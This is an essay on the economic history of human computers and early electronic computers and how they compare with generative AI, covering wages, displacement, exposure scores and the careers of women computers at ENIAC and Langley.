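# Who gains when machines take over mental work: early computers and AI compared

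## What is being compared, and what does it mean to gain?

American businesses began using electronic computers in the 1950s for work that people already did with pencils, ledgers and desk calculators, such as working out payrolls, adding up accounts and preparing tables of figures. Since late 2022 employers have also taken up generative AI, software that produces text, program code or images on request. It can draft a letter or summarise a file, for example. Economists and historians often use the history of computers to forecast who will gain from AI. In these forecasts, "gain" can refer to a wage, a job, a profit or a lower price, and the people who get one of these often do not get the others.

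### From hand calculation to generative AI

For more than three centuries, "computer" was the name of an occupation. *The Ancient History of Computers and Code* (Baines, 2024) traces the first recorded use of the word to 1613, when the poet Richard Braithwaite applied it to a gifted arithmetician. In the eighteenth century, a network of computers under Britain's Astronomer Royal calculated the Nautical Almanac, the tables sailors used to find their position at sea. By the early twentieth century, observatories and telephone companies were hiring computers too, many of them women with degrees. Smithsonian magazine's *Before Computers Were Machines, They Were Women* (2026) describes one of them, Sallie Pero, who studied mathematics at Barnard and Columbia and became a computer at the telephone company AT&T in 1915. Historians now call people who calculated by hand or with a desk machine "human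 computers".

Large offices had machines for sorting and adding long before they had computers. Herman Hollerith, a former employee of the US Census Bureau, patented an electro-mechanical tabulating machine in 1889, and the Bureau used it on the 1890 census, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census*. It read punched cards, one for each person, with a hole position for each kind of fact. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Herman Hollerith's Tabulating Machine*, experts had expected the count to take 13 years without the machine, and the Bureau finished ahead of schedule. Hollerith's company later became part of IBM.

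Electronic computers came out of the Second World War, when the US Army needed firing tables for its guns and a single shell's trajectory took 30 to 40 hours to compute by hand. In June 1945 six women who worked as computers for the Army began to operate ENIAC, an early electronic computer under development at the University of Pennsylvania. They set switches and plugged in cables for each calculation. Two of ENIAC's designers, John Mauchly and Presper Eckert, went on to develop UNIVAC for large businesses as well as the Census Bureau. By then the word "computer" was shifting in meaning from a person to a machine. In Communications of the ACM, Herbert Bruderer quotes a 1953 British account of the staff who prepared astronomical tables, which included the forecast that "complete mechanization of these computations cannot be long delayed". Most of the staff were computers, and many of these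 computers were young women who worked at desk machines.

General Electric was the first US business to install an electronic computer, a UNIVAC at its new appliance plant in Louisville, Kentucky. Computerworld's *GE Appliance Park still an IT innovator* dates its arrival to January 1954. But Grad, who wrote some of the plant's first programs, remembers in *The First Commercial Computer Application at General Electric* (2006) that it was sold in 1954 and delivered in early 1955. GE used it for payroll and factory planning, and other large firms soon installed their own computers.

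How fast hand calculation disappeared depends on whether one counts the calculations or the people doing them. A Christian Science Monitor review of David Alan Grier's history of human computers says that machines did nearly all the calculation by the 1960s. Smithsonian magazine reports that teams of human computers worked until the 1980s. Both may be right, since a few machines could do most of the country's arithmetic while many laboratories still kept people for the rest.

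Personal computers then moved computing from special rooms to workers' desks. IBM released its PC in 1981, and three years later personal computers had reached about 20 percent of the public (Harvard Gazette, 2024). Generative AI spread faster. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and by August 2024 nearly 40 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that it had also spread faster at work than the PC, counting from each technology's first mass-market product.

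Many workers use AI, but it accounts for a small share of working hours. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports from a national tracking survey that 45.2 percent of employed adults in the United States used generative AI for their jobs in May 2026, while it accounted for 6.3 percent of working hours. Gallup's figures in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) show a similar pattern. In the third quarter of 2026, 53 percent of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16 percent used it daily.

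### One office, three effects

A task is one unit of work within a job. Machines usually take over individual tasks and seldom a whole job at once. People were dividing mental work into tasks before electronic machines existed. At the Mathematical Tables Project, a US government relief scheme that began in 1938, the mathematician Gertrude Blanch broke complex calculations into simple steps that many people with only basic skills could do side by side.

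In this invented example, a 1950s billing office employs four clerks, who each earn $50 for a forty-hour week. They send out 800 bills a week, and each bill takes twelve minutes: six to work out the amount, four to record and file it, and two to deal with the customer's questions. The firm then rents a machine that works out the amounts. Each bill now needs six minutes of a clerk's time, so 800 bills take eighty hours, and two clerks can do the work of four. Economists call this displacement. *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, uses the term for any case in which capital takes over tasks that people used to perform.

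A machine also makes the product cheaper, so the firm may sell more of it. If the machine's rent is $50 a week, the cost of a bill falls from 25 cents to just under 19. Suppose the firm then cuts its prices, wins customers and sends 1,200 bills. It now needs three clerks. It needs all four again only at 1,600 bills, twice the old number, and even then the cost of a bill has fallen by less than 40 percent. This effect alone restores the lost jobs only if demand responds very strongly to price (economists call such demand elastic), and billing is a small part of the price of whatever the firm sells.

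Sometimes demand does not grow when work gets faster. By 1793 the Nautical Almanac's human computers worked so efficiently that they had tables ready ten years ahead. Baines relates that the Board of Longitude thought this too far ahead and suspended the work for several years, and the computers lost their livelihood. This happened because they had become faster at making tables when nobody wanted more of them, not because a machine had taken over their tasks.

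The machine also creates new tasks. Somebody in the billing office has to punch the orders onto cards, check the results and correct the program when the tax rate changes. If this work takes forty hours a week, it is a new job, and the office with 1,200 bills employs four people again. Economists call this creation of new work the reinstatement effect. But the fourth person may be a newcomer with different training and pay, and one of the original clerks may be out of work.

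Whether employment rises or falls depends on the relative size of these effects. The split of income between people and machines is more predictable. According to the NBER summary, automation always reduces labour's share of output. Leaving aside paper and rent, the billing office once spent all of its $200 a week on wages. With two clerks and the machine, it spends $100 out of $150 on wages. With three clerks and a machine operator at the same pay, it spends $200 out of $250, so more business and the new task restore only part of labour's share.

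### Who can gain or lose

At 800 bills a week the machine saves the firm $50, and nothing in the technology settles who gets the money. The owners can keep it as profit. If rival firms rent the same machine, competition may pass it to customers. The two remaining clerks may manage to bargain for some of it. The maker of the machine, if it has no competitor, could raise the rent to nearly $100 before the firm lost its reason to rent. Each of these people stands in a different relation to the machine:

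| Group | In the billing office | A possible gain | A possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbents: workers already in the occupation when the machine arrives | The four clerks | Better pay for the tasks that remain, or a move to a new one | Dismissal, or a worse job elsewhere |
| Entrants: people who would have joined the occupation later | The school-leaver the firm would have hired next year | A first job working with the machine | No vacancy |
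| Workers whose skills complement the machine, so that their own tasks become more valuable | The accountant who uses the figures, the programmer | Higher pay, more openings | A later machine that does their tasks too |
| Employers and owners | The firm | Lower costs | An expensive machine that does not work |
| Makers of the machine | The company that rents it out | Rent and sales | A competitor with a better machine |
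| Customers | The people who receive the bills | Lower prices, quicker service | Mistakes that are harder to get corrected |

Statistics can easily miss the difference between incumbents and entrants. If two of an office's four clerks leave to marry or retire and the firm does not replace them, it has halved the office without dismissing anybody. A count of layoffs would miss the harm to the two young people who would have been hired, and who never learn of the loss themselves.

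Who gains also depends on the length of time considered. General Electric bought its UNIVAC in 1954 and underestimated how hard it would be to fit into the business. The machine was not fully operational until 1956, and reports of the trouble gave other possible buyers "the jitters", in the words of the Computer History Museum's *Making UNIVAC a Business*. After one year, neither the buyer nor the maker had gained much. Later the machine saved General Electric a good deal of time on sales reports and other calculations. The maker gained less from its early start. Grad recalls that IBM's later models replaced Univac's as the leading machines at General Electric.

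For workers, the longest period that matters is roughly forty years, the length of a working life. A clerk who was 25 in 1954 reached 65 in 1994. In that time an occupation can shrink while the people who would once have entered it train for something else, and the country can grow richer even though particular clerks never recover their old pay. Weber (2021), in *Relax. Machines Already Took Our Jobs*, a historical essay for the Computer History Museum, argues that the harm to workers depends on how fast the change happens, because slow change gives young people time to train for new roles, while fast change makes large numbers of workers redundant in mid-career. The argument is plausible, though Weber supports it with examples rather than measurements.

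Four years have passed since ChatGPT's release, which is long enough to say who gains from AI after one year but not over longer periods. So far, the mix of occupations in the United States has changed about as fast as it did after 1984 and 1996, which Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* treats as the starts of the commercial computer and internet eras. This comparison covers only the early years of each technology, and the personal computer's effect on offices was still far from complete in 1988.

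### What AI exposure measures

Because outcomes take so long to appear, many forecasts start from an AI exposure score, which estimates how much of an occupation's work current AI could do or speed up. The most widely used version comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023) by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Human raters and the AI model GPT-4 judged about 19,000 tasks from a US Department of Labor database of occupations. A task counts as exposed if a large language model (the kind of program that runs a chatbot), or software built on one, would at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. By this measure, about 80 percent of American workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19 percent have at least half.

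Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, set out the arithmetic for turning tasks into a score for an occupation. A task that a chatbot can speed up on its own counts as 1. A task that would need additional software or the ability to read images counts as one half, and any other task as 0. Each number is then multiplied by the share of working time that the task takes. A billing clerk today might spend half the day working out bills, which a chatbot can do, a third entering them in the company's accounts, for which it would need a connection to the company's systems, and a sixth on the telephone with angry customers:

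exposure = (1/2 × 1) + (1/3 × 1/2) + (1/6 × 0) = 2/3

Giving half credit for work that needs extra software is a convention. The clerk's score is 50 percent with no credit for such work and 83 percent with full credit. Mouchel and colleagues conclude that no data can settle this choice, and in their own index the choice determines whether the number of exposed workers is above or below the 2023 figure.

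Even a perfectly accurate exposure score would not predict job loss. The 1950s office needed two clerks to handle 800 bills and four to handle 1,600, although its tasks, its machine and therefore its exposure were the same in both cases. The score leaves out demand, new tasks and the price of the machine. Eloundou and colleagues also did not predict when firms would adopt the technology, and their measure does not distinguish tools that help a worker from tools that replace one.

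The scores are also unstable. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which researchers had three newer AI models apply the 2023 rules, and the resulting average exposures differed by a factor of 3.6. In the comparison that IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* describes, the share of occupations with high direct exposure ranged from 14 to 51 percent, depending on the model. When compared with local employment data, one model's scores predicted job losses and another's predicted job gains. A researcher who used only one of those two models would not have seen the disagreement.

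Exposed workers do not necessarily use AI. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, asked American workers in four survey rounds, from August 2025 to May 2026, which of their main tasks they did with its help. Exposure scores accounted for between 5 and 53 percent of the differences in use across occupations, depending on the score. Use also varied widely among people who did nearly the same work, and it did not exceed 70 percent in any task. Clerical and administrative work tended to have high exposure scores but comparatively low use. Bick and colleagues suggest that these workers may have modest technical skills and may face rules on compliance and data privacy, neither of which is considered in judging how long a task takes.

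## Why did organisations want machines to do the work of calculators and clerks?

Saving wages was the oldest reason for wanting a machine to do mental work. This argument developed from a calculating office that a French engineer set up in the 1790s, modelled on a pin workshop. Armies and companies also bought machines because they needed answers sooner or feared falling behind a competitor.

### Logarithms made like pins

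Gaspard de Prony directed France's land survey during the Revolution. The government had adopted decimal measures, including a right angle of 100 degrees instead of 90, which made the existing trigonometric tables useless. It asked de Prony for new ones and a vast table of logarithms, the numbers that let people multiply by adding. He realised he would not live long enough to finish them by the old methods. In an 1824 talk, translated as *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables*, he recalled picking up Adam Smith's *Wealth of Nations* in a bookshop and opening it by chance at the chapter on the division of labour, which describes a pin workshop where each worker does one small step. He decided to manufacture his logarithms "as one manufactures pins".

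Four or five eminent mathematicians chose the formulas. Seven or eight experienced calculators used them to work out the starting numbers on the top line of each sheet. Seventy or eighty people then filled in the other 99 lines, each doing 900 to 1,000 additions or subtractions a day. The workshop did every calculation twice as a check. The finished tables held about 2.3 million numbers, of which at most 1 percent came straight from a formula.

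The method of differences let people who could only add and subtract calculate mathematical tables. The square numbers run 1, 4, 9, 16, 25. The gaps between them are 3, 5, 7 and 9, and each gap is 2 more than the last. The next gap is therefore 9 + 2 = 11, and the next square is 25 + 11 = 36. Someone who doesn't know what a square number is can continue the table this way for pages. Logarithms need more columns of differences and fresh starting numbers for each sheet, but each line still takes only addition and subtraction.

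The English mathematician Charles Babbage explained why this arrangement saves money in *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832). Smith had pointed to faster workers, less time lost between tasks and the invention of machines, but Babbage thought Smith had missed the most important cause. A person who does a whole job needs enough skill for its hardest part, and the employer pays for that skill all day, even during the easiest part. An employer who divides the job can buy only as much skill as each step needs.

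Babbage calculated the wages for making a pound of pins, which took ten people a little over seven and a half hours. The lowest paid was a boy on 4½ pence a day, and the highest paid was the man who coated the pins with tin, on 72 pence. The ten workers' wages for the pound came to nearly 13 pence. If the man who did the tinning had done all the work himself at the same speed, his wages would have been 46 pence, about 3.6 times as much. He would have spent more than half his time putting heads on pins, for which the usual pay was 15 pence a day.

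An example with invented wages shows why a calculating office might want a machine. Suppose the office pays five mathematicians 10 shillings a day each, eight planners 5 shillings each, and eighty people who add and subtract 2 shillings each. The daily wage bill is 50 + 40 + 160 = 250 shillings, compared with 930 if all 93 were mathematicians. Dividing the work therefore saves 680 shillings a day without any machine. The eighty adders are the lowest paid, but they account for 64 percent of the remaining wage bill, so an employer who wants to save more will look first at replacing them. A machine that replaced them all could save at most 160 shillings a day, minus its own cost.

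Babbage openly acknowledged that when the division of labour reduces a trade to one step, people can learn it quickly, more of them enter it, and "the wages will soon fall". The gain then goes to employers and, where they compete, to their customers. De Prony's adders did benefit, since the job was open to people with almost no schooling. He remembered with satisfaction that his workshop had also given many of them a refuge from the politics of the Revolution.

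### From simple steps to machines

Work that managers had divided in this way was the easiest to mechanise, because each step already followed a written rule that needed no judgement. The steps recurred thousands of times, so the cost of a machine could be spread over many uses. De Prony had also noticed that the most accurate sheets came from the workers who least understood the work. Babbage concluded that a machine with no understanding could do it. To show how, he asked readers to picture three clocks side by side, linked so that each stroke of one moves the hand of the next. Such clocks would add the differences and strike the square numbers in order. He planned a calculating engine on this principle as "a substitute for the whole of the third section of computers", meaning the people who did the additions.

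It took about a century for machines to make the idea practical. According to Daston's *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950*, Babbage's engine never did useful work, and the first calculating machine to sell in any numbers, the Thomas Arithmometer, came into wide use only in the 1870s. Even then, insurance companies complained of breakdowns. Cheap human labour was hard to beat while machines were expensive and unreliable.

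Machines did not always save money at first. In 1928 Leslie Comrie, who became superintendent of the British Nautical Almanac in 1930, wanted to rent a punched-card machine to calculate a table of the Moon's positions. Rent, cards, electricity and operators' wages came to £607, compared with £500 a year for the old method. The superintendent at the time justified the expense by the speed and accuracy that would follow. In the 1930s the new methods proved at least 20 percent cheaper.

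Part of that saving came from lower wages. Comrie gave the work to lower-paid juniors, a group of unmarried women, in place of what he called "old-time highly-paid computers", many of whom had worked at home. This is Babbage's principle with a machine added. The new arrangement also needed a great deal of planning. Comrie had once been able to tell one man to "Do the Moon Transit" and receive pages for the printer four or five months later. Now six or seven people shared the job, working from 100 or more sets of instructions, and preparing the work took up 20 to 30 percent of the whole. "First organize, then mechanize" was the motto of Georges Bolle, who introduced similar machines in the accounts of a French railway.

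### Speed for the guns

In the Second World War, the US Army wanted machines for a different reason, to calculate firing tables for its guns. Every new type of gun needed one of these booklets, which told soldiers what angle to use at each distance, and the Army could not use the gun without it. The Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory had a differential analyzer (a mechanical calculating machine), the use of a larger one at the University of Pennsylvania, punched-card equipment and about 200 human computers. *Description of the ENIAC and Comments on Electronic Digital Computing Machines* (Eckert, Mauchly and colleagues, 1945) records the Laboratory's fear that these would not be enough.

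Weik (1961) gave the usual comparison in *The ENIAC Story*, a history from the same Laboratory. A skilled person with a desk calculator needed about 20 hours to work out a 60-second shell flight, the differential analyzer took 15 minutes, and ENIAC took 30 seconds. By these figures, ENIAC was 2,400 times as fast as the person but only 30 times as fast as the analyzer. The time by hand is the least certain of the three. The University of Pennsylvania's *The Need for Speed* puts it at 12 hours and the American Physical Society at up to 40, which would make ENIAC between 1,440 and 4,800 times as fast as a person.

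These times leave out the work of preparing the machine. In its announcement of ENIAC, the War Department (1946) said that the first problem would have taken trained people 100 years of work and that ENIAC finished it in two weeks. Computing took only two hours of that, and the rest was spent reviewing the results and the details of operation. Weik adds that in the early years each new kind of problem took weeks to set up and check. ENIAC was at its best when it could run the same calculation many times with different numbers, as for a firing table. De Prony's sheets also repeated the same calculation with different numbers.

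Eckert and colleagues said that the wartime aim was to get results in time, and that speed could be worth having even if it raised costs. The government's spending on ENIAC rose from an initial $61,700 to almost $487,000. The machine was still being tested in November 1945, after the war had ended, so the urgency that had justified the spending had passed by the time it was ready.

Speed also made it practical to solve new problems. Eckert and colleagues described a study of the air pressure on a fast-moving shell that would take about 8,000 hours on a machine with mechanical parts. Nobody would attempt that, so the Laboratory would use a wind tunnel or test firings instead. ENIAC could do it in about 125 hours under ideal conditions. In such a case the machine replaces wind-tunnel work rather than human computers. The War Department told the public that ENIAC would free scientists from "drudgery"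 and that mathematicians were needed more than ever to analyse problems and plan the steps. The Department had an interest in praising the machine, but its account fits de Prony's office, where the mathematicians and planners would have kept their jobs if a machine had replaced the adders.

ENIAC, however, was badly suited to office work because it could do 5,000 additions a second but read only about 200 digits a second from punched cards. Payroll work puts large quantities of numbers through simple arithmetic, and Eckert and colleagues warned that ENIAC would lose much of its advantage on jobs of that kind.

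### Selling the computer to the office

In the early 1950s few managers could see how a business would use a computer. John Diebold, a management writer, argued in his 1952 book *Automation*, which popularised the word, that companies had designed their paperwork around the limits of human clerks. He thought a computer would remove those limits because it could process information faster and more reliably.

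A growing clerical payroll was reason enough for employers to want machines. In The Saturday Evening Post's *How Automation Made America Work Harder*, the historian Jason Resnikoff says that the number of American clerical workers doubled from 4.5 million in 1947 to 9 million in 1956. By 1954, a quarter of all women who worked for wages were clerks. Resnikoff believes that the main attraction of computers was the hope of a smaller clerical staff, which would be less likely to form a union. Consultants were selling reports on "White-Collar Restiveness" at the time, which shows that some managers were worried, but not that worry about unions decided which firms bought computers.

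Many large companies already had punched-card departments that prepared payrolls, sales figures and stock records, and the first office computers mostly did the same jobs. By 1957 half of American companies with more than 5,000 office workers had at least one large computer, and all of those with a computer still used punched-card machines as well. Payroll was a popular first job because it was done every week by fixed rules, and because many firms already had their employees' details on cards. In 1967 Richard Canning and Roger Sisson wrote in a textbook for data-processing managers that many organisations still regarded data processing as the old tabulating work "with chromium plating".

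### Savings on paper

If a computer did the same work that people had done, the case for it had to rest on cost. General Electric made that case in the Harvard Business Review in 1954, writing that a UNIVAC would pay for itself by preparing the payroll of 5,000 employees in two hours a day, and that any other work it did would be pure gain. The company's own UNIVAC was still two years from full operation. In 1955 a researcher at Harvard Business School counted at most a dozen business computers doing administrative work, and thought that only two or three were in full operation. By then IBM had orders for 99 of its large office machines, and the hardware for a typical large installation cost about $2 million.

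Before ordering a computer, a company would usually carry out a feasibility study. A team added up the clerks and punched-card machines that the computer would replace and compared the saving with the cost of renting, running and programming it. The result could depend on a single guess about how long the machine would last. In an invented example, a computer saves $50,000 a year after running costs, and programming and training cost $400,000 at the start. The firm gains $100,000 if the machine lasts ten years but loses $150,000 if it lasts five. In his 1956 book *Office Work and Automation*, Howard Levin worked through the usual estimates and found that they could justify buying a computer that lasted ten years, but that one lasting five was not worth buying or renting. By the end of the decade, transistor machines had made all the early models obsolete.

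The other estimates were just as unreliable. Some studies were wrong by a factor of ten about how long a program would take to run, and most treated programming as a one-time expense, but it turned out to be permanent and growing. They also tended to assume that nearly all the clerks in a computerised department would no longer be needed. Later research put the real figure between none and a quarter.

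The smaller IBM 650, of which businesses were using more than 1,100 by 1958, rented for an average of $3,750 a month. One Massachusetts insurance clerk of the period, Mary Roberge, earned $47.50 a week, so by a rough calculation the rent would have paid for about 18 clerks like her. If a computer replaced a quarter of the clerks in a department, the department needed about 73 clerks for the savings to cover the rent, not counting programmers' pay. A firm that could send back some of its punched-card machines needed fewer.

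Companies kept ordering computers for reasons that had little to do with measured savings. Delivery took a year or two, and IBM gave priority in its programming courses to customers who had already ordered, so it made sense to order first and decide later. Some companies ordered a machine before they knew what they would do with it. In 1953 W. B. Worthington of Hughes Aircraft warned that the first firm in each industry to go electronic would gain a lead that its rivals could not safely allow. The people who studied whether to buy a computer also had a personal interest, since they had spent months learning about computers and could end up in charge of a new department if they recommended buying one.

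It is hard to say how much prestige motivated organisations to buy computers, because buyers would not have listed it as a reason in a feasibility study. Most probably expected to save money, but few had evidence that they would. There is little sign that companies that waited until 1960 suffered from the delay.

A company considering generative AI today can test it far more cheaply, since its employees can try it on their own work before the company orders anything. Turning the result into a saving is still difficult. Nordqvist reports survey figures showing that generative AI takes up about 6 percent of American working hours, shared among the 45 percent of employees who use it. If it doubled the speed of work in those hours, employers would get the same work done in about 6 percent less time, and the average user would save between five and six hours in a forty-hour week. Because this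 saving is spread across many jobs, a firm would have to regroup the remaining tasks into fewer jobs to cut its wage bill, as Comrie did at the Nautical Almanac. Until it does, any gain comes as extra output or a lighter week for employees.

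## What happened to the people employed as computers?

Human computing reached its largest scale in the United States between the late 1930s and the end of the Second World War. Some human computers could only add, while others had degrees in mathematics. Their later careers also varied widely, and historians know far more about those of the graduates.

### Who did the work

The Mathematical Tables Project, the New York relief scheme where Gertrude Blanch planned the calculations, had about 450 staff at its peak. *Prehistory*, a history by the US standards agency NIST, describes it as the largest computing organisation in the world. *The 2,132nd Meeting of the Society*, a 2001 lecture on human computers by the historian David Alan Grier, explains that a relief scheme had to use methods that needed many people. Most of the staff only added. Fewer subtracted, fewer still multiplied by a single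 digit, and one or two people did the division. The adders did not understand negative numbers, so they worked with black and red pencils. A rule posted on the wall required anyone who had to add a black number to a red one to pass the sheet to another group.

The Army's computers had far more schooling. During the war the Ballistic Research Laboratory recruited about 200 women for work that men had done in the First World War, according to *When Computers Were Women* (Light, 1999). The group at the University of Pennsylvania grew to about 80 women and three men. W. Barkley Fritz, who had worked on ENIAC himself, collected some of these women's recollections in *The Women of ENIAC* (1996). When recruiters ran out of women with mathematics degrees, they took other graduates who knew some mathematics, and then high-school graduates who had been good at it. The recruits learned to calculate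 a shell's position at every tenth of a second of its flight. The civil service graded them as "subprofessional", whether or not they had a degree.

A third large group worked at the Langley laboratory in Virginia, the main research centre of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), which became part of NASA in 1958. McLennan and Gainer (2012), in a history for NASA, write that Langley began with five women in 1935 and had trained about 400 by 1946. The women read pressure measurements from films of wind-tunnel tests, did the calculations and plotted the results, work that engineers had previously done themselves.

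In the 1940s a junior computer at Langley earned $1,440 a year and a chief computer $3,200. Men with similar qualifications often started as junior engineers at $2,600. But women's other options usually paid less. Rowena Becker had earned $550 a year as a teacher in North Carolina before she joined in 1942, and Smithsonian magazine's *"Hidden Figures" and Human Computers* notes that computers earned more than secretaries and typists.

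Langley also gained from the arrangement. In 1942 a visitor from the aircraft company Curtiss reported that a computer did more in a morning than an engineer could do in a day. If that was right, the wages for a given calculation, based on the starting salaries of computers and engineers, fell to less than 28 percent of their former level. Langley made this saving, the kind Babbage had described, before it had an electronic machine.

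During the 1940s Langley also began to hire Black women with degrees, and it put them in a segregated group called the West Area Computers. It required all its Black computers to take a chemistry course before they could start, so Miriam Mann had to take one even though she had a chemistry degree. In the cafeteria she found a "colored" sign on the tables at the back. Another woman accepted a job in the chemistry division, but Langley sent her to the West Area group because the division did not employ Black staff.

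### Jobs that ended before the machines arrived

Many human computers left the occupation before an electronic machine could do their work. The government stopped running the Tables Project as a relief scheme in early 1943, and a smaller staff continued on war contracts and later on Navy money. When the National Bureau of Standards opened a mathematics laboratory in 1947, fifteen of the project's staff moved to Washington to join it, according to NIST's *Beginnings*. They were about 3 percent of the project's peak staff and included Milton Abramowitz and Irene Stegun, who later edited a best-selling handbook of mathematical functions. Blanch went to the laboratory's branch in Los Angeles and ended her career as a senior scientist for the Air Force. Nobody seems to have recorded where the adders went, but many probably found other jobs quickly because employers were short of workers in 1943.

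In November 1945, while engineers were still testing ENIAC, the Army transferred the Pennsylvania group's work to Aberdeen, Maryland, and the group broke up. Lila Todd, who supervised one of its sections, told Fritz that she was one of the few who chose to go. Hand calculation continued at Aberdeen, which hired Homé McAllister to compute firing tables by hand in July 1946, five months after ENIAC's public demonstration.

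Light describes similar losses elsewhere. The government dropped most of its wartime research projects after Japan's surrender. By 1946, men back from the war had taken most of the open computing jobs at the Bureau of Standards. Two years later, the Department of Labor reported that teaching and insurance were again the main fields open to women with mathematics degrees. Someone like Becker who went back to teaching at her old salary would have earned over 60 percent less than even a junior computer. No one appears to have measured how these women's earnings changed.

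Grier says most of the wartime groups had disbanded long before 1952, when electronic computers were steadily replacing the few that remained. The number of human computers therefore fell by far more than the number who lost their jobs to machines.

### The women who set up ENIAC

Accounts differ on how the Army picked the six computers who became ENIAC's first operators. Herman Goldstine, the Army's liaison to the project, remembered choosing the best. By Todd's account, the Army asked each of the eight supervisors to name somebody they could spare, and it did not let the supervisors themselves apply because that would have interrupted work on the firing tables. Jean Jennings, the second reserve, got her place because one woman did not want to give up a nice apartment and the first reserve was on holiday.

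The operators had no manual, so they used wiring diagrams and conversations with the engineers to work out how to make the machine solve a problem. They also learned to trace a fault almost to the individual vacuum tube. Light argues that the project's leaders gave this work to women because they had classed it as clerical before they knew what it involved. It turned out to need mathematics and a close knowledge of the hardware, but neither the women's job grade nor the publicity changed to reflect this.

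The War Department's press releases named three men as mainly responsible for ENIAC. The New York Times reported that it took 15 seconds to solve a problem that would have taken a trained man several weeks, but left out the time the women had spent setting it up. The Army cropped the two women out of the background of an ENIAC photograph for a recruiting advertisement. Light accepts that the Army had a reason, since the operators were civilians, but shows that such omissions happened repeatedly. Tympas (2020), in *From the Display of a Digital-Masculine Machine to the Concealed Analog-Feminine Labour*, adds that the cropped picture hid how much human work the machine needed, and that demand for programming grew as computers spread.

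Light gives strong evidence that the women went without credit. It is harder to say how much this harmed them, because most of the six soon left for other reasons. Marlyn Wescoff resigned in December 1946 to get married. Frances Bilas left in 1948, before the birth of her first child, and Ruth Lichterman left Aberdeen after about two years to marry. Jennings led a team that helped to convert ENIAC into a machine that could store its own program. She then worked until 1951 for the company that made UNIVAC, and returned to full-time work only in 1967, as an editor at a publisher. Only Betty Snyder had a long unbroken career in computing. She wrote much of the software for the first UNIVAC, helped to standardise the programming language FORTRAN, and retired in 1983.

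### Langley's slow change

At Langley, human and machine computers worked side by side for decades. The laboratory acquired a large Bell computing machine in 1947 and set up a group under Sara Bullock to program it, while the rest of the women continued to use desk calculators. McLennan and Gainer say that human computers worked there into the 1970s, and NASA elsewhere says into the 1980s. The change therefore took between 25 and 40 years, long enough for many of the women to retire or move to other work before their jobs ended. Langley hired Christine Darden as a computer as late as 1967. She had studied programming at college, and she spent five years computing and programming without a promotion. She then transferred to research on sonic booms, earned a doctorate and became an engineer.

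For a time the machines created some work for people who could calculate by hand. Grier notes that some human computers moved to checking programs by recalculating the results. In the best-known case, Katherine Johnson checked the figures for John Glenn's 1962 orbital flight. It took her a day and a half, and according to the National Women's History Museum's *Women and Computing*, her numbers matched the machine's.

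The order that closed the West Area group on 5 May 1958 moved most of its members to research sections. *Memo from NACA Associate Director Floyd L. Thompson Regarding the Dissolution of Computers Unit* (Thompson, 1958) assigned the ten remaining members to new posts. Nine went to research sections, most of them wind tunnels or similar test facilities, and only the group's head, Dorothy Vaughan, went to a computing branch. Most of these women therefore kept their employer and moved closer to the engineers. The closing is often described instead as a move into electronic computing, and the National Park Service's *Places of Hidden Figures* says that Vaughan and many other computers took jobs in a new computing division that was not segregated. Others may have joined that division later or from elsewhere in Langley.

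Vaughan became an expert in FORTRAN, which was designed for scientific formulas, and the National Archives records that she worked as a programmer until she retired in 1971. Mary Jackson left the pool to work with an engineer at a wind tunnel and became an engineer herself in 1958. Evans (2017) writes in *Hidden Figures No Longer* that Jackson had to fight for permission to take the classes she needed, because the school that held them did not admit Black students.

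### The people nobody traced

The best-known stories are about women such as Johnson, Jackson and Vaughan, who all remained at the laboratory until they retired. Their careers support a hopeful reading, in which the machine took over the arithmetic and the women moved up to better work. But a historian can find such people through decades of records and colleagues, while a woman who computed for three years and then moved away under a married name is much harder to trace.

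The samples are small. Beverly Golemba's study of Langley's computers, described in the catalogue of the *Beverly E. Golemba papers*, rests on interviews with thirteen women, including Vaughan and Jackson. Nathalia Holt's book *Rise of the Rocket Girls* is about the women who calculated the paths of space missions at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, as NBC DFW notes, and it too covers only people Holt could find. The Human Computer Project, which grew out of research on Langley, was still trying to recover the names of all the women who had worked there and at NASA's other centres. No study appears to have followed a whole group of human computers, which would require such a list, though economists have done this for telephone operators.

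Fritz's article comes closest to answering this question, but it leaves a wide range of possibilities. It describes the careers of eleven women who joined the Army's computing staff during the war. Five of them, nearly half, either had long careers in computing or returned to it after raising children. If none of the other 190 or so did the same, the share for the whole staff was about 2.5 percent. The true figure is probably between the two. Fritz wrote about women connected with ENIAC, so he was more likely to find people who had moved into programming.

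Most of the women in his article left to marry or have children, so it would be wrong to count them as displaced by a machine. Still, their choices depended partly on their employers. The head of research at Pennsylvania's engineering school hesitated to give Jennings her programming contract because, she later realised, he was afraid she would become pregnant and leave. Langley kept married women on and in 1943 arranged a nursery for employees' children, which may help to explain why more long careers are recorded there. Where women left early, an employer could replace hand calculation with machines without dismissing anybody.

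### What helped those who moved

A mathematics degree helped but was not essential. Snyder had studied journalism, and Wescoff had trained to teach social studies and English. Marie Bierstein had majored in French and Spanish before she became a computer and then an ENIAC programmer. When the Army raised the grade of the programming jobs, she had to take university courses to qualify for her own job. Training took place during working hours and was closely related to the job. Wescoff remembered about three months of all-day mathematics classes.

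The ENIAC operators' knowledge of the problems mattered at least as much. They had calculated trajectories by hand, so they could tell when the machine's answer was wrong and work out why. Jennings thought knowing both the problem and the machine made them as good as the engineers at finding faults. Two other operators calculated a test trajectory by hand, following the machine's steps, so the team could check the program.

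Those who moved into new work also had growing employers and a new occupation, programming, with hardly anybody in it. Langley's staff grew from 940 in 1941 to 3,220 in 1945. In *Coding Used to Be a Woman's Job*, the historian Janet Abbate says that there were more computing jobs after the war than qualified people, so women "were pulled in". Programming later became mostly male, but in the late 1940s no returning soldier had experience of it.

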